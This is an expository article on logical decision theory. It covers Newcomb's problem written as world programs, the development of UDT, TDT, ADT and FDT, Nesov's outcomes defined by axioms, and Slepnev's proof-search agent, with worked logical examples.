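# Outcomes Defined by Axioms in Logical Decision Theory

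## Decision problems in which the world is a program

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and wants. Logical decision theories are a family of decision theories that grew largely out of discussions on the internet forum LessWrong from 2009 onwards. An agent that follows one of them treats its choice as the output of a computation rather than as a single physical event. It weighs whatever follows logically from that output, including what happens wherever someone else copies or predicts the same computation. Much of the early work made this precise by writing the agent and the world as two computer programs. The world program returns a number measuring how well things turn out, and the agent program is designed to make that number large. In a later version, a set of axioms, rather than a program, defines the outcome.

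### Newcomb's problem in a few lines of code

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to take only B, and she has since left. The agent must decide whether to take both boxes or only B.

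The two established theories disagree about whether to take A. Causal decision theory (CDT) compares what each act would bring about. It recommends taking A as well as B, because the contents of B can no longer change and A adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) compares how good the news of each act would be. It recommends leaving A behind, because news of having done so is very good. Causal agents typically get $1,000 and evidential agents get $1,000,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she pays for an action she can foresee, whatever reasoning led to it.

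Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turned the story into a program with a perfect predictor. With 1 for "take only B" and 2 for "take both", it amounts to this:

```
def world():
    box_A = 1000
    box_B = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return box_B
    return box_A + box_B
```

The program represents the predictor as a call to agent() on the line that fills box B. If agent() returns 1, the program returns 1,000,000; if agent() returns 2, the program returns 1,000. The causal reasoner also considers 1,001,000 and 0, but the program can't return either amount, because the two calls to agent() would have to return different values.

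Neither program takes any input, which makes the problem strange, as Vladimir Nesov (2010) pointed out in *Controlling Constant Programs*. An ordinary control problem has a variable to adjust and a formula for how the result depends on it. Here, replacing each call to agent() with the agent's code turns world() into one long program with nothing left to vary, even though the calls look like such a variable. Nesov calls a program without parameters a constant program. Its code alone determines its output, just as the code of a program that prints the thousandth prime determines that the output is 7919.

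Nesov argues that the agent can, in a sense, influence the output of world() even though it is fixed, because the agent may not know what it is. The agent has the code of world() but usually cannot tell what it returns. Running the code would not help, because world() calls agent(), which would run world() again, and so on endlessly. But the agent settles the truth of one kind of statement, such as "agent() == 1", by deciding what to do, and statements about world() follow from it. Slepnev's agent searches for proofs of those consequences.

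### A predictor with different code

An easier method for the program above is to replace every call to agent() with 1, then with 2, and keep whichever returns the higher value. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) takes this approach. Its environment is a program that takes the agent's policy as its argument, and the best policy is the one for which the environment returns the highest value. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin, both players' moves are calls to the same policy, so cooperation returns 10, defection returns −5, and the 20 for defecting against a cooperator never arises.

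Nesov constructed a case that this method gets wrong. The predictor now runs a program of her own:

```
def world2():
    box_A = 1000
    box_B = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return box_B
    return box_A + box_B
```

The program agent2() provably gives the same output as agent() but may otherwise be completely different. For example, agent() might be a long exhaustive search, and agent2() two lines written by someone who worked out on paper what the search would return. Suppose we vary only the one visible call to agent(). If agent2() returns 1, the choice seems to be between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000; if it returns 2, between 0 and 1,000. Taking both boxes yields 1,000 more either way. This is the causal argument again, and it fails because it compares combinations of outputs that cannot occur.

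So the places where agent() appears in the code do not show how the outcome depends on the agent. Nesov's third variant, world3(action), takes the agent's choice as an explicit parameter, while agent2() still makes the prediction. The problem is the same as before, but written this way, it may lead the agent to focus on the parameter and overlook the prediction. Nesov's remedy for this "explicit dependence bias" is to substitute agent() for the parameter, disregard where the substitution was made, and work out the dependence again from the definitions of agent and world. In a comment under Slepnev's post, Nesov extended the idea to a world program containing two programs that both provably match the agent's, neither written in the agent's own code. The agent then influences the world at two points without appearing anywhere in its text.

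*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* also accounts for this mistake. It traces the causal answer to an environment in which something overrides the policy after the predictor has run it, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the agent's hardware at the last moment. world3(action) has the same structure. The program-search account differs from Nesov's over who finds the dependence. A defender of program search can reply that a correct description of the environment would call the policy wherever the policy matters, including in the prediction. But whoever writes that description must already know that agent2() and agent() agree, and for Nesov, deciding consists mostly of establishing such facts.

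Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this kind of link with two calculators of different design, on opposite sides of the globe, that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although no signal passes between them. They call the relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function if both compute it.

### Preferences over the runs of programs

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), published a year before Slepnev's post, lets an agent care about more than the number a single program returns. The agent is an algorithm S that knows its own source code. It receives a string X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. S cares about a list of programs ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩, and its utility function assigns a number to each list of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, one history per program. An execution history records everything that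 happens as a program runs, so the utility function can distinguish between two runs that return the same number after very different events.

Dai already allowed for predictors like agent2(). If P contains a subroutine that is logically equivalent to S, the choice of Y affects how P runs even though P never calls S. The link can be partial as well: a subroutine might return only the first bit of what S returns, or agree with S on some inputs and not on others. Since no agent can see all the logical consequences of its choice, Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for them, and left open how it would work. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out exactly. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the programs run as in the list E if the algorithm answers X with Y. The expected utility of Y is

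$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E),$$

and the algorithm returns the Y for which this is largest.

In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Nesov introduced in March 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai models this as one program with two equally weighted runs, and the agent starts each with $100. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that pays ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 in both runs. Dai's agent therefore pays, even after it has seen heads, because it still has preferences about the run with tails.

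Dai later fixed a fault in the rule, which chose an output for each input separately. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the fault with another coin flip. The agent sees how the coin landed and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have picked the other amount had the coin landed the other way. Depending on its prior beliefs, an agent that considers each side of the coin separately may pick $10 because it expects to pick $10 on the other side. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, chooses the mapping from inputs to outputs all at once and always takes the $20.

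### Four theories in order

Eliezer Yudkowsky had the idea before Dai, but Dai published first. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's post to 13 August 2009. One reason Dai gave for writing it was that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon. Yudkowsky published a summary six days later.

Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, and with it the output of every other instance of that computation (*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, 2009). TDT adds nodes for the results of computations to a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) gives a longer account.

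Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent picks the policy that looks best from its prior beliefs, without first updating on its observations. A TDT agent does update, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* describes this as the theory's fundamental mistake.

Nesov named the study of control over constant programs ambient decision theory (ADT) because the agent may exert its influence from anywhere in the world's definition and has to find out where. LessWrong defines ADT as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "not", "and", "for all" and "there exists") in place of the mathematical intuition. It studies how an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines.

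Functional decision theory (FDT) dates from 2017, when Yudkowsky and Soares tried to write up what TDT and UDT have in common. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Yudkowsky and Soares invited Dai to co-author the paper, but Dai declined because, according to LessWrong, it had moved towards causal reasoning, while Dai wanted UDT to stay closer to EDT.

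Of the four, ADT leans hardest on formal logic, and its agent can get no further than its proofs.

### Theories, proofs and models

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover the next number, addition, multiplication and induction, which is the principle that if 0 has some property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then every number has it. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a machine can check it. Two of PA's axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(n) is the number after n. Hence 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2, which is nearly a formal proof that 1 + 1 = 2.

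ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is much stronger than PA and proves facts about whole numbers that PA cannot. It describes sets, including infinite ones, and mathematicians can construct the real numbers within it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, ZFC is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Adding the axiom 0 = 1 to PA makes it inconsistent, because PA already proves that 0 is not the successor of any number. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the extended theory proves every statement, including that world() returns a trillion.

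A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all its axioms are true. For example, a theory of addition might have four axioms: order does not matter, grouping does not matter, adding 0 changes nothing, and every x has an opposite that brings it back to 0. The whole numbers, including the negative ones, are a model of this theory. The hours on a clock face are another, with 12 in the role of 0. The statement "something other than 0 gives 0 when doubled" is true on the clock, where 6 + 6 = 0, but false for the whole numbers. Deductions preserve truth, so whatever the axioms prove holds in every model. These axioms can therefore neither prove nor refute the statement, which means it is independent of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) also sets out the converse for first-order logic, that a statement true in every model of the axioms has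 a proof.

More axioms would settle the clock example, but Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem limits this remedy for richer theories. If a theory is consistent, includes a modest amount of arithmetic and has axioms that a machine can recognise, then some statement of arithmetic is independent of it. The continuum hypothesis, that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, is a famous statement about infinite sets that is independent of ZFC. Gödel proved in the 1930s that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

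Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A sound theory proves only true statements about the structure it is supposed to describe. Since PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore gives a theory that is consistent but unsound. An agent that reasoned in this theory would never contradict itself but could still believe false things about its outcome.

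### What no program can return

A function is computable if some program returns its value for every input after finitely many steps. For example, a program can determine whether any given whole number is prime, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every n, whether the n-th program ever halts. Because no program can finish printing the digits of a number like the square root of 2, a real number counts as computable if a program can approximate it to any requested accuracy. The square root of 2 is computable in this sense, but most real numbers are not, since there are only as many programs as whole numbers and there are far more reals. Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly composed program halts, is an example of an uncomputable real number. Once the encoding of programs is fixed, this definition specifies exactly one number, but no program can approximate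 it to every requested accuracy.

A definition can thus specify a number that no world program could return. Slepnev's world() returns an ordinary finite number. Dai's utility function is defined over the runs of programs, although Dai kept to programs for simplicity and remarked that the discussion would extend to universes no program computes. The agent facing world2() never runs the world. It only needs to prove what each of its possible actions implies about the outcome, and one can prove things about Chaitin's constant too. This raises the question of whether the thing the agent influences must be a program.

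## Writing an outcome as a set of axioms

Nesov wrote on 7 October 2010, in a sequel to *Controlling Constant Programs*, that a set of axioms can define the outcome, and that the axioms need not describe a program. Such an outcome is called an axiomatic outcome and written O.

The construction starts from a theory in which the agent looks for proofs. Call it S. It could be PA or ZFC, or any other theory strong enough to describe how programs run. S has no vocabulary for the agent's choice or for how things turn out, so Nesov adds two constants, which are names for particular things in the way that 0 is. A names the action the agent actually takes, and O names the actual outcome. Each constant comes with axioms that connect it to things S can already describe. The agent can then look for proofs of statements such as

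$$A=1 \Rightarrow O=1{,}000{,}000,$$

meaning "if the action is 1, the outcome is 1,000,000". Nesov calls these statements moral arguments. When the agent's time for proving things is up, it compares the moral arguments it has found, picks the one with the best outcome and takes the action in its "if" part.

Logicians call adding names this way extension by definitions, and mathematicians do it routinely. The official vocabulary of ZFC has symbols only for equality and membership, and mathematicians define everything else, including the empty set and the number 2. A proper definition yields no new theorems in the old vocabulary. One reader of Nesov's post concluded that definitions cannot extend a theory at all, but Nesov replied that they add theorems containing the new names. PA with A and O proves the same facts about numbers as PA alone, plus statements such as the moral argument above.

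### How a program becomes a formula

The axiom for A has to capture what the agent program returns, although PA has symbols only for 0, the next number, addition and multiplication. For example, a simpler program might start with 1, double it ten times and return the result. PA has no symbol for powers of 2, but a formula can describe the program's run: "there is a list of eleven numbers that starts with 1, doubles at each step and ends in x". Gödel found a way to encode a list of numbers as a single number, so this description translates into a formula of arithmetic with one blank, x. The formula is true only when x is 1024. For other programs, the list records the successive states of the computer's memory, and the formula requires each state to follow from the previous one by the program's rules.

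The agent works with proofs, so S must also be able to prove things about the formula. A formula represents a program that returns 2 if S proves that 2 satisfies the formula and that nothing else does. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is strong enough for this, though it has only seven axioms and lacks induction. Q proves every instance of the law that order does not matter in addition, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but not the general law itself. It can still prove what any halting program returns, because a finished run has finitely many elementary steps and Q can prove each one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the properties of numbers that formulas represent in this sense are exactly the decidable ones, those a program can test for. This holds in Q and in any consistent formal theory that contains it, so a stronger theory represents no additional properties.

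Let α(x) be the formula for "agent() returns x". The axiom for A is then α(A). If agent() returns 2, S proves A = 2, because S proves the general statement "whatever satisfies α is 2". Proving separately that 1 fails to satisfy α, that 3 fails to satisfy it, and so on would not be enough, because some models of arithmetic contain extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. Without the general statement, A might name one of those.

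S therefore proves which action the agent takes, but the agent stops searching before it finds that proof. It might stop after a fixed number of steps or when it finds a sufficiently good moral argument, and then it acts. This helps because an agent that proved its own action too early could use that knowledge to prove worthless statements about the actions it does not take.

### Dropping the world program

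A world program can supply the axiom for O in the same way. If ω(x) represents "world() returns x", the axiom is ω(O). Nothing in the rest of the construction depends on where ω came from, because the agent only proves statements about O. (If it did manage to work out the number that O names, the outcome would no longer be open to its influence.)

Nesov therefore lets an arbitrary collection of axioms define O and calls such definitions "world concepts". O can then be a real number, an infinite set or any other mathematical structure. For example, Newton's laws describe positions and speeds as real numbers, which no program can handle with complete precision. But ZFC can express these laws, and an agent can derive the conservation of energy from them and use it to rule out some outcomes.

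A can likewise be defined by any correct definition of what agent() returns, including one that gives no method for finding the value. The agent itself must remain a program, as Nesov remarked in a comment under *Controlling Constant Programs*, because something has to search for the proofs and act on them.

This kind of control requires only what Nesov calls logical determinism, which means that a definition settles what it defines. The world need not be deterministic, and the thing defined need not develop in time at all. In principle any definition can be controlled, but many do not depend on what a given agent does. For example, if O is defined as the thousandth prime, it is 7919 whatever the agent does.

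### Newcomb's problem in axioms

Take the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs her own program, agent2(). Let π(x) represent "agent2() returns x", and let the constant B name the amount in the opaque box. With PA as the theory, the axioms are

$$\begin{aligned}
&\alpha(A)\\
&\pi(1)\Rightarrow B=1{,}000{,}000 &\qquad &\pi(2)\Rightarrow B=0\\
&\alpha(1)\Rightarrow O=B &\qquad &\alpha(2)\Rightarrow O=B+1{,}000.
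\end{aligned}$$

The top line defines the action, the middle line describes how the predictor fills the box, and the bottom line describes what the agent takes home. The axioms for B and O do not mention A, in keeping with Nesov's view that it is up to the agent to discover how the outcome depends on the action.

The agent discovers it by comparing the two programs and proving that they return the same number, so α(x) holds exactly when π(x) does. If A = 1, the axiom α(A) gives α(1), so O = B. The link between the programs also gives π(1), so B = 1,000,000. This proves the moral argument A = 1 ⇒ O = 1,000,000. If A = 2, the same steps give α(2), π(2), B = 0 and O = 1,000. The agent takes one box because that gives the larger O.

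When the world program calls agent() in both places, the agent can skip the comparison. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* treats this version and points out that both moral arguments follow from the world's source code alone.

Suppose the agent takes one box, so that O is 1,000,000. Replacing the four axioms about B and O with the single axiom O = 1,000,000 would not change O's value, but the agent could no longer discover that taking both boxes leads to 1,000. Nesov describes this using the philosophical distinction between sense and denotation. The denotation of a name is what it stands for, and its sense, which the agent has to work with, is the way the definition picks that thing out.

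One reader had objected to this idea when the outcome was still a program. An agent with limited time may be able to prove more about one program than about another that always returns the same result, so the reader suggested that a function would capture what the agent wants better than a program does. Nesov maintained that the constant's definition matters and its value doesn't matter at all. The drawback is that two agents with equivalent goals may act differently because one definition is easier to reason about.

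### Formulas the agent can recognise

At the end of its search, the agent has to turn a formula into an action. This step takes place outside the theory, and Nesov describes it as reading text. The agent has a list of formulas that it knows how to carry out, and it looks for the formula itself on the list, not the number the formula stands for. The list could be odd enough that the strings "2+2" and "5" both mean "pull the second lever" while the string "4" means nothing.

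The symbol A is not on the list. It names whatever the agent ends up doing, so an instruction to "do A" would not tell the agent which action to take. The agent can instead prove a moral argument that connects A with a formula on the list, such as A = 1 ⇒ O = 1,000,000, and then carry out "1". If A counted as a possible action and O as a possible outcome, the tautology A = A ⇒ O = O would be a moral argument.

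Outcomes need a list too, because the agent must be able to rank the formulas it finds. This helps in Newcomb's problem. Before the agent connects the two programs, it can prove only that A = 1 leads to O = B and that A = 2 leads to O = B + 1,000. The causal argument for taking both boxes compares exactly these two statements. But "B" is not on the list of possible outcomes, so neither statement is a moral argument, and the agent must keep searching until it learns what B is in each case.

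Nesov uses the term "possible worlds" for the outcomes that occur in the moral arguments an agent proves. In Newcomb's problem, any whole number might be a possible outcome, but only 1,000,000 and 1,000 are possible worlds. The possible worlds may share a property that the possible outcomes don't. For example, they might all be prime even if the possible outcomes are all the whole numbers. The definitions of A and O determine the possible worlds, so nobody has to specify them when setting up the problem.

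### An outcome that is an infinite set

Lists of formulas are indispensable when the outcome is too large to write out. Imagine an endless row of lamps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let O be the set of numbers whose lamps are lit. The agent again returns 1 or 2. The theory is ZFC, and three axioms define O as a set of whole numbers:

1. 0 is in O.
2. If n is in O, then n + A is in O.
3. Every set of whole numbers with these two properties contains all of O.

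The third axiom ensures that no lamp is lit without a reason. (The second mentions A only for brevity. It could refer to the output of agent() through α, as the axioms for Newcomb's problem do.)

Suppose A = 1. Lamp 0 is lit, and whenever a lamp is lit the next one is too, so by induction O is the set of all whole numbers. Suppose instead that A = 2. The set of even numbers contains 0, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so by the third axiom O contains only even numbers. Induction shows that it contains all of them. The agent has now proved

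$$A=1\Rightarrow O=\{0,1,2,3,\dots\},\qquad A=2\Rightarrow O=\{0,2,4,6,\dots\}.$$

Each proof takes a few lines, but a program that tried to print either set would never finish. The agent's list contains finite descriptions, "all whole numbers" and "all even numbers", and the agent ranks those. If the agent prefers one set to another whenever the first contains everything in the second and more, it returns 1.

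### Preference and the utility function

The agent uses outcomes only to rank moral arguments, so any feature of an outcome that does not affect its rank is unnecessary. Nesov therefore replaces O with a constant U, the actual utility, and moral arguments take the form A = 1 ⇒ U = 10. In Newcomb's problem, U can simply be the amount of money. For the lamps, one more axiom would define U as 1 if O contains every whole number and 0 otherwise.

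Nesov calls the axioms that define U "preference". The word usually means a ranking of many possible outcomes, but here it means the definition of a single value. Multiple outcomes appear only as the agent proves what U would equal under each action.

Once the agent has proved its moral arguments, it can discard the preference, because the two statements A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000, together with the axioms for A, determine U just as well as the original axioms about boxes and predictions did. Nesov sees the purpose as turning separate definitions of action and utility into a description of utility in terms of action. Discarding the preference is safe only if one of the moral arguments covers the action the agent actually takes, which is guaranteed when the agent chooses from the actions those arguments cover.

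With many possible actions, the agent can't prove a separate moral argument for each. It can look for a utility function instead. In Nesov's definition, this is a function F that meets two conditions:

- The agent proves F(A) = U.
- For each possible action X, the agent can prove F(X) = Z for some possible utility Z.

Suppose the agent must return a whole number up to a million and proves that U = A × (1,000,000 − A). It then has a utility function and can find the best action, 500,000, by ordinary algebra. The second condition excludes the function that gives the value U for every input. That function trivially satisfies F(A) = U, but the agent can't use it to prove which number any action leads to.

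Nesov also proves that there is only one utility function on the possible actions. Let F and G be utility functions, and suppose that the agent proves F(X) = 5 and G(X) = 7 for some possible action X. If A = X, then U = F(A) = F(X) = 5 and U = G(A) = G(X) = 7. This is a contradiction, so the agent has proved that it will not take X. As long as the agent never proves in this way that it will not take a possible action, F and G must agree on all possible actions.

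The utility function is unique only because the agent stops before it can prove what it will do. If the definition covered everything S can prove, rather than only what the agent proves before it stops, the function would not be unique. For an agent that takes one box, S proves A = 1 and U = 1,000,000, so S proves F(A) = U for every function F with F(1) = 1,000,000, whatever the value of F(2).

### Checking a definition

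Nesov allows any collection of axioms, but some collections define nothing and others define too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), the traditional account has two requirements for a definition. It must be conservative, which means that it adds no new theorems in the old vocabulary, and it must make every sentence containing the new name translatable into a sentence without it. For a name, the simplest way to meet both requirements is to prove that exactly one thing satisfies ψ, a formula in the old vocabulary, and then write "O is the x such that ψ(x)".

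The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the result of these tests depends on the starting theory. For decision problems, the right starting theory is S plus only the statement that A is 1 or 2. The full theory S with the axiom α(A) already proves which action the agent takes, so tests that start from it can miss a fault in what the axioms imply about the other action.

A definition of the outcome O may describe a number that doesn't exist. For example, let O be "the smallest number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". PA is consistent, so there is no such number. Adding this definition to PA as an axiom implies that PA is inconsistent. The resulting theory is unsound but still consistent, so an agent could reason from it indefinitely without reaching a contradiction. Adding "or 0 if there is no such number" fixes the definition.

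**Does only one thing satisfy it?** The lamp axioms fail this check without the third axiom. If A = 2, O could be the even numbers, or all the whole numbers, or the even numbers together with 7, 9, 11 and every later odd number. The agent would still have a moral argument for action 1, which lights every lamp with or without the third axiom, but it would have none for action 2. Alessandro Padoa's method of 1900 gives the general test, which is that the axioms do not define O if two models agree on everything except what O names. Evert Beth later proved a converse for first-order logic, that if the axioms fix what O names in every model of the starting theory, some formula ψ defines it explicitly. PA and ZFC are both first-order theories, so an outcome definition that passes the checks can always be written as "the x such that ψ(x)".

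**Does it leave the action free?** Suppose the axioms for the outcome include both

$$O=1{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A=1\Rightarrow O=1{,}000{,}000.$$

Someone might write this pair after learning how the game ended, by adding the result to a correct rule. If A = 1, the rule gives O = 1,000,000, but the added result is O = 1,000. Together these imply 1,000 = 1,000,000, which PA refutes, so the axioms prove A ≠ 1. The starting theory left both actions open, but the description of the world has ruled one out. If the agent takes one box anyway, α(A) proves A = 1 and the whole theory is inconsistent. If the agent takes both boxes, the theory remains consistent but is useless for judging what taking one box would have earned, because A = 1 is false and S therefore proves A = 1 ⇒ O = Y for every Y.

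The definition fails the existence part of this check because no number satisfies both axioms when A = 1. If the starting theory proves that exactly one value satisfies a definition, adding that definition never restricts the action. The same fault can arise without anyone writing down O = 1,000. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a theory that proves both that A = 1 leads to 1,000,000 and that A = 1 leads to 42 also proves that A is not 1.

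Nesov later ran into trouble with axioms of his own. Nesov (2012), in *Consequentialist Formal Systems*, kept A and U as defined symbols but tried to build the decision into the theory. For every statement C and every utility value u, the theory would have the axiom

$$\big[(\text{C is provable}\Rightarrow U=u)\ \text{and}\ U\le u\big]\Rightarrow C.$$

The theory was meant to contain C as a theorem if proving C would bring about the best possible utility. In a comment, Stuart Armstrong took C to be 0 = 1 and u to be a known upper limit on utility. If 0 = 1 is not provable, the first condition holds trivially and the second holds by assumption, so the axiom implies 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the theory proves that 0 = 1 is provable, and therefore that every other statement is too. Each axiom then reduces to "if U = u, then C". If U can take only finitely many values, and the theory proves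 this, it proves every statement C. Nesov agreed that the axioms did not work as stated.

### When O differs between models

Every model of the theory assigns a value to both A and O. If O is the output of a program that halts, all models assign it the same number, because S proves which number it is. If the axioms define O too loosely, different models can assign it different values. With A = 2 and no third axiom for the lamps, one model has only the even lamps lit and another has them all lit. Neither model is more correct, because both satisfy the axioms. These axioms describe a family of outcomes, so whoever wrote them needs to add an axiom to specify one.

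O can differ between models even when nothing is wrong with its definition. The repaired definition, "the smallest number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, or 0 if there is no such number", picks out exactly one element in each model. In the ordinary whole numbers, that element is 0. But PA also has models in which "PA is inconsistent" is true, and there O is one of the extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. This difference doesn't make the definition fail Padoa's test, because the two models' arithmetic already differs without O.

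"All whole numbers" describes different sets in different models of ZFC, and some of these sets contain extra, nonstandard elements. No first-order theory with an infinite model has only one model. An agent that proves O is the set of all whole numbers has proved that O fits that description in each model, which is all its ranking of formulas requires.

The variation matters more when it affects which action is better. Suppose the agent bets on the continuum hypothesis, which ZFC neither proves nor refutes. O is 1 if agent() returns 1 and the hypothesis is true, or if agent() returns 2 and the hypothesis is false; otherwise O is 0. This definition passes all three checks. Action 1 wins the bet in some models of ZFC and action 2 wins in others, so ZFC proves neither A = 1 ⇒ O = 1 nor A = 1 ⇒ O = 0.

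## Working out what an action leads to without running the world

Even when the axioms settle what each action leads to, the agent still has to work it out. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gives a complete procedure for doing this with a world program, simple enough to write in any ordinary programming language. The procedure carries over almost unchanged to outcomes defined by axioms.

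### A search through proofs

The agent goes through every possible proof up to some maximum length. It notes each one that ends in a statement of the form "agent() == a implies world() == u", where a is an action and u is a number. At the end it finds the statement with the largest u and returns the a from that statement:

```
def agent():
    best_action, best_value = 1, -infinity
    for text in all_texts_up_to(MAX_LENGTH):
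        if text is a valid proof of "agent() == a implies world() == u":
            if u > best_value:
                best_action, best_value = a, u
    return best_action
```

The statement in quotation marks is only text. The agent reasons about the code of both programs but never calls either of them, so it can't start the endless loop in which each runs the other. The search always ends, because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. If the agent finds no statement of the right form, it takes a default action, here 1.

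In Newcomb's problem, the search finds the two short proofs that need only the code of world(). They show that returning 1 leads to 1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to 1,000, so the agent returns 1. Both calls to agent() in world() then return 1, so world() returns 1,000,000.

This method is hopeless in practice. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 10²⁹⁵ texts of 200 symbols, and a fully formal proof of even these two statements would probably be longer than that. One reader objected that the search would be too slow even for this toy problem. Slepnev agreed, and suggested that a more realistic agent might listen to proofs instead of looking for them, for example by reading books on game theory. Checking a proof is quick. The post was meant to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider several actions, although its code allows only one.

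### Why the chosen statement comes true

An "if … then" statement in logic is true whenever its "if" part is false. Since agent() returns only one number, one of the two statements above is true merely because its "if" part is false. The other is informative because the agent makes its "if" part true by acting on it.

Although the search covers a huge number of proofs, none of them can show that taking both boxes yields a billion. A comment under Slepnev's post explains why, and its argument simplifies to a few steps. Suppose that the agent returned 2.

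1. The search must have found a proof that agent() == 2 implies world() == u, for some u of at least 1,000,000.
2. It also found the short proof that agent() == 2 implies world() == 1,000.
3. The two results together prove that agent() does not return 2.
4. Since agent() halts and returns 2, PA also proves that it returns 2.

PA would then be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent returns 1. A similar argument shows that world() then returns 1,000,000. PA proves agent() == 1 and hence world() == 1,000,000. If world() returned anything else, PA would prove that too and be inconsistent.

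The argument assumes that the search is long enough to reach a correct statement about each action. If the search stopped before reaching the proof about taking both boxes, the billion-dollar proof would have nothing to contradict, and a spurious proof could decide the action. The argument also assumes that the theory is consistent. For an axiomatic outcome, the theory must also be sound, because there may be no finished run of a program to contradict a false theorem.

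For example, suppose the outcome O is 50 if the agent returns 2. If it returns 1, O is 100 when some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and 0 otherwise. An agent that reasons in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that action 1 leads to 100 and action 2 to 50. It therefore returns 1 and gets 0, and it never derives a contradiction that would reveal the mistake.

Someone who trusts PA can thus predict that the agent will take one box in Newcomb's problem. One reader asked why the agent can't make the same prediction during its search. If it did, it would have a proof that it does not return 2, and from that it could prove that returning 2 leads to a billion. The reader then realized that the prediction relies on the consistency of PA, which PA itself cannot prove.

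The agent's rule for choosing also has to stay out of its axioms. Another reader proposed adding an axiom that if one action leads to a better outcome than a second, the agent does not take the second. In Newcomb's problem, the theory can then prove A = 1 in a few lines. This means that A = 2 is false, so the theory also proves A = 2 ⇒ O = 1,000,000,000. Since it proves A = 1 ⇒ O = 1,000,000 as well, the new axiom yields A ≠ 1, a contradiction. A reply to the proposal concluded that the designer may use the rule to check the agent from outside, but the agent must not use it to work out what its actions lead to.

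The argument covers only the action that the agent takes. If the search finds that action 1 leads to 5 and action 2 leads to 1,000, the agent returns 2 and receives 1,000. The argument does not show that the agent would have received 5 by returning 1, except in the sense that a proof of this exists.

Slepnev's claim that the agent does well is also limited to worlds where the outcome depends only on what agent() returns. A world program could inspect the agent's code or time its calculation, and penalize it for how it reaches its decision. No agent can do well in every such world, since for any agent someone can write a world that penalizes that agent in particular.

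### Substituting an action and running the code

The obvious alternative is simulation, which means substituting each action for agent() and running the result. Several readers asked what searching for proofs adds to this. Slepnev conceded that it adds little when the world halts and calls agent() by name, but said the exception is a world that contains a disguised copy of the agent.

In world2(), the predictor's program, agent2(), is a disguised copy of the agent. The substitution misses it, so the simulating agent has to run it. If agent2() also simulates, it runs world2(), which runs agent2() again, and neither program returns an answer.

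*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a post from the same discussions, analyses this case by dividing an agent into parts. A simulator runs code for a limited number of steps, and a correlator looks for proofs that two pieces of code return the same value. An agent with only a simulator stops running agent2() without getting a result, treats the prediction as unknown and takes both boxes. The post explains causal decision theory this way. An agent with a correlator can prove agent() = agent2() without finding out what either returns, and it takes one box.

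The post's author at first thought that running code and comparing source texts would be enough to find every such link. A commenter replied with the example of two programs, f() and g(), that take too long to run. It is easy to see that f() + g() equals g() + f() because addition is commutative, but applying that law takes a theorem prover.

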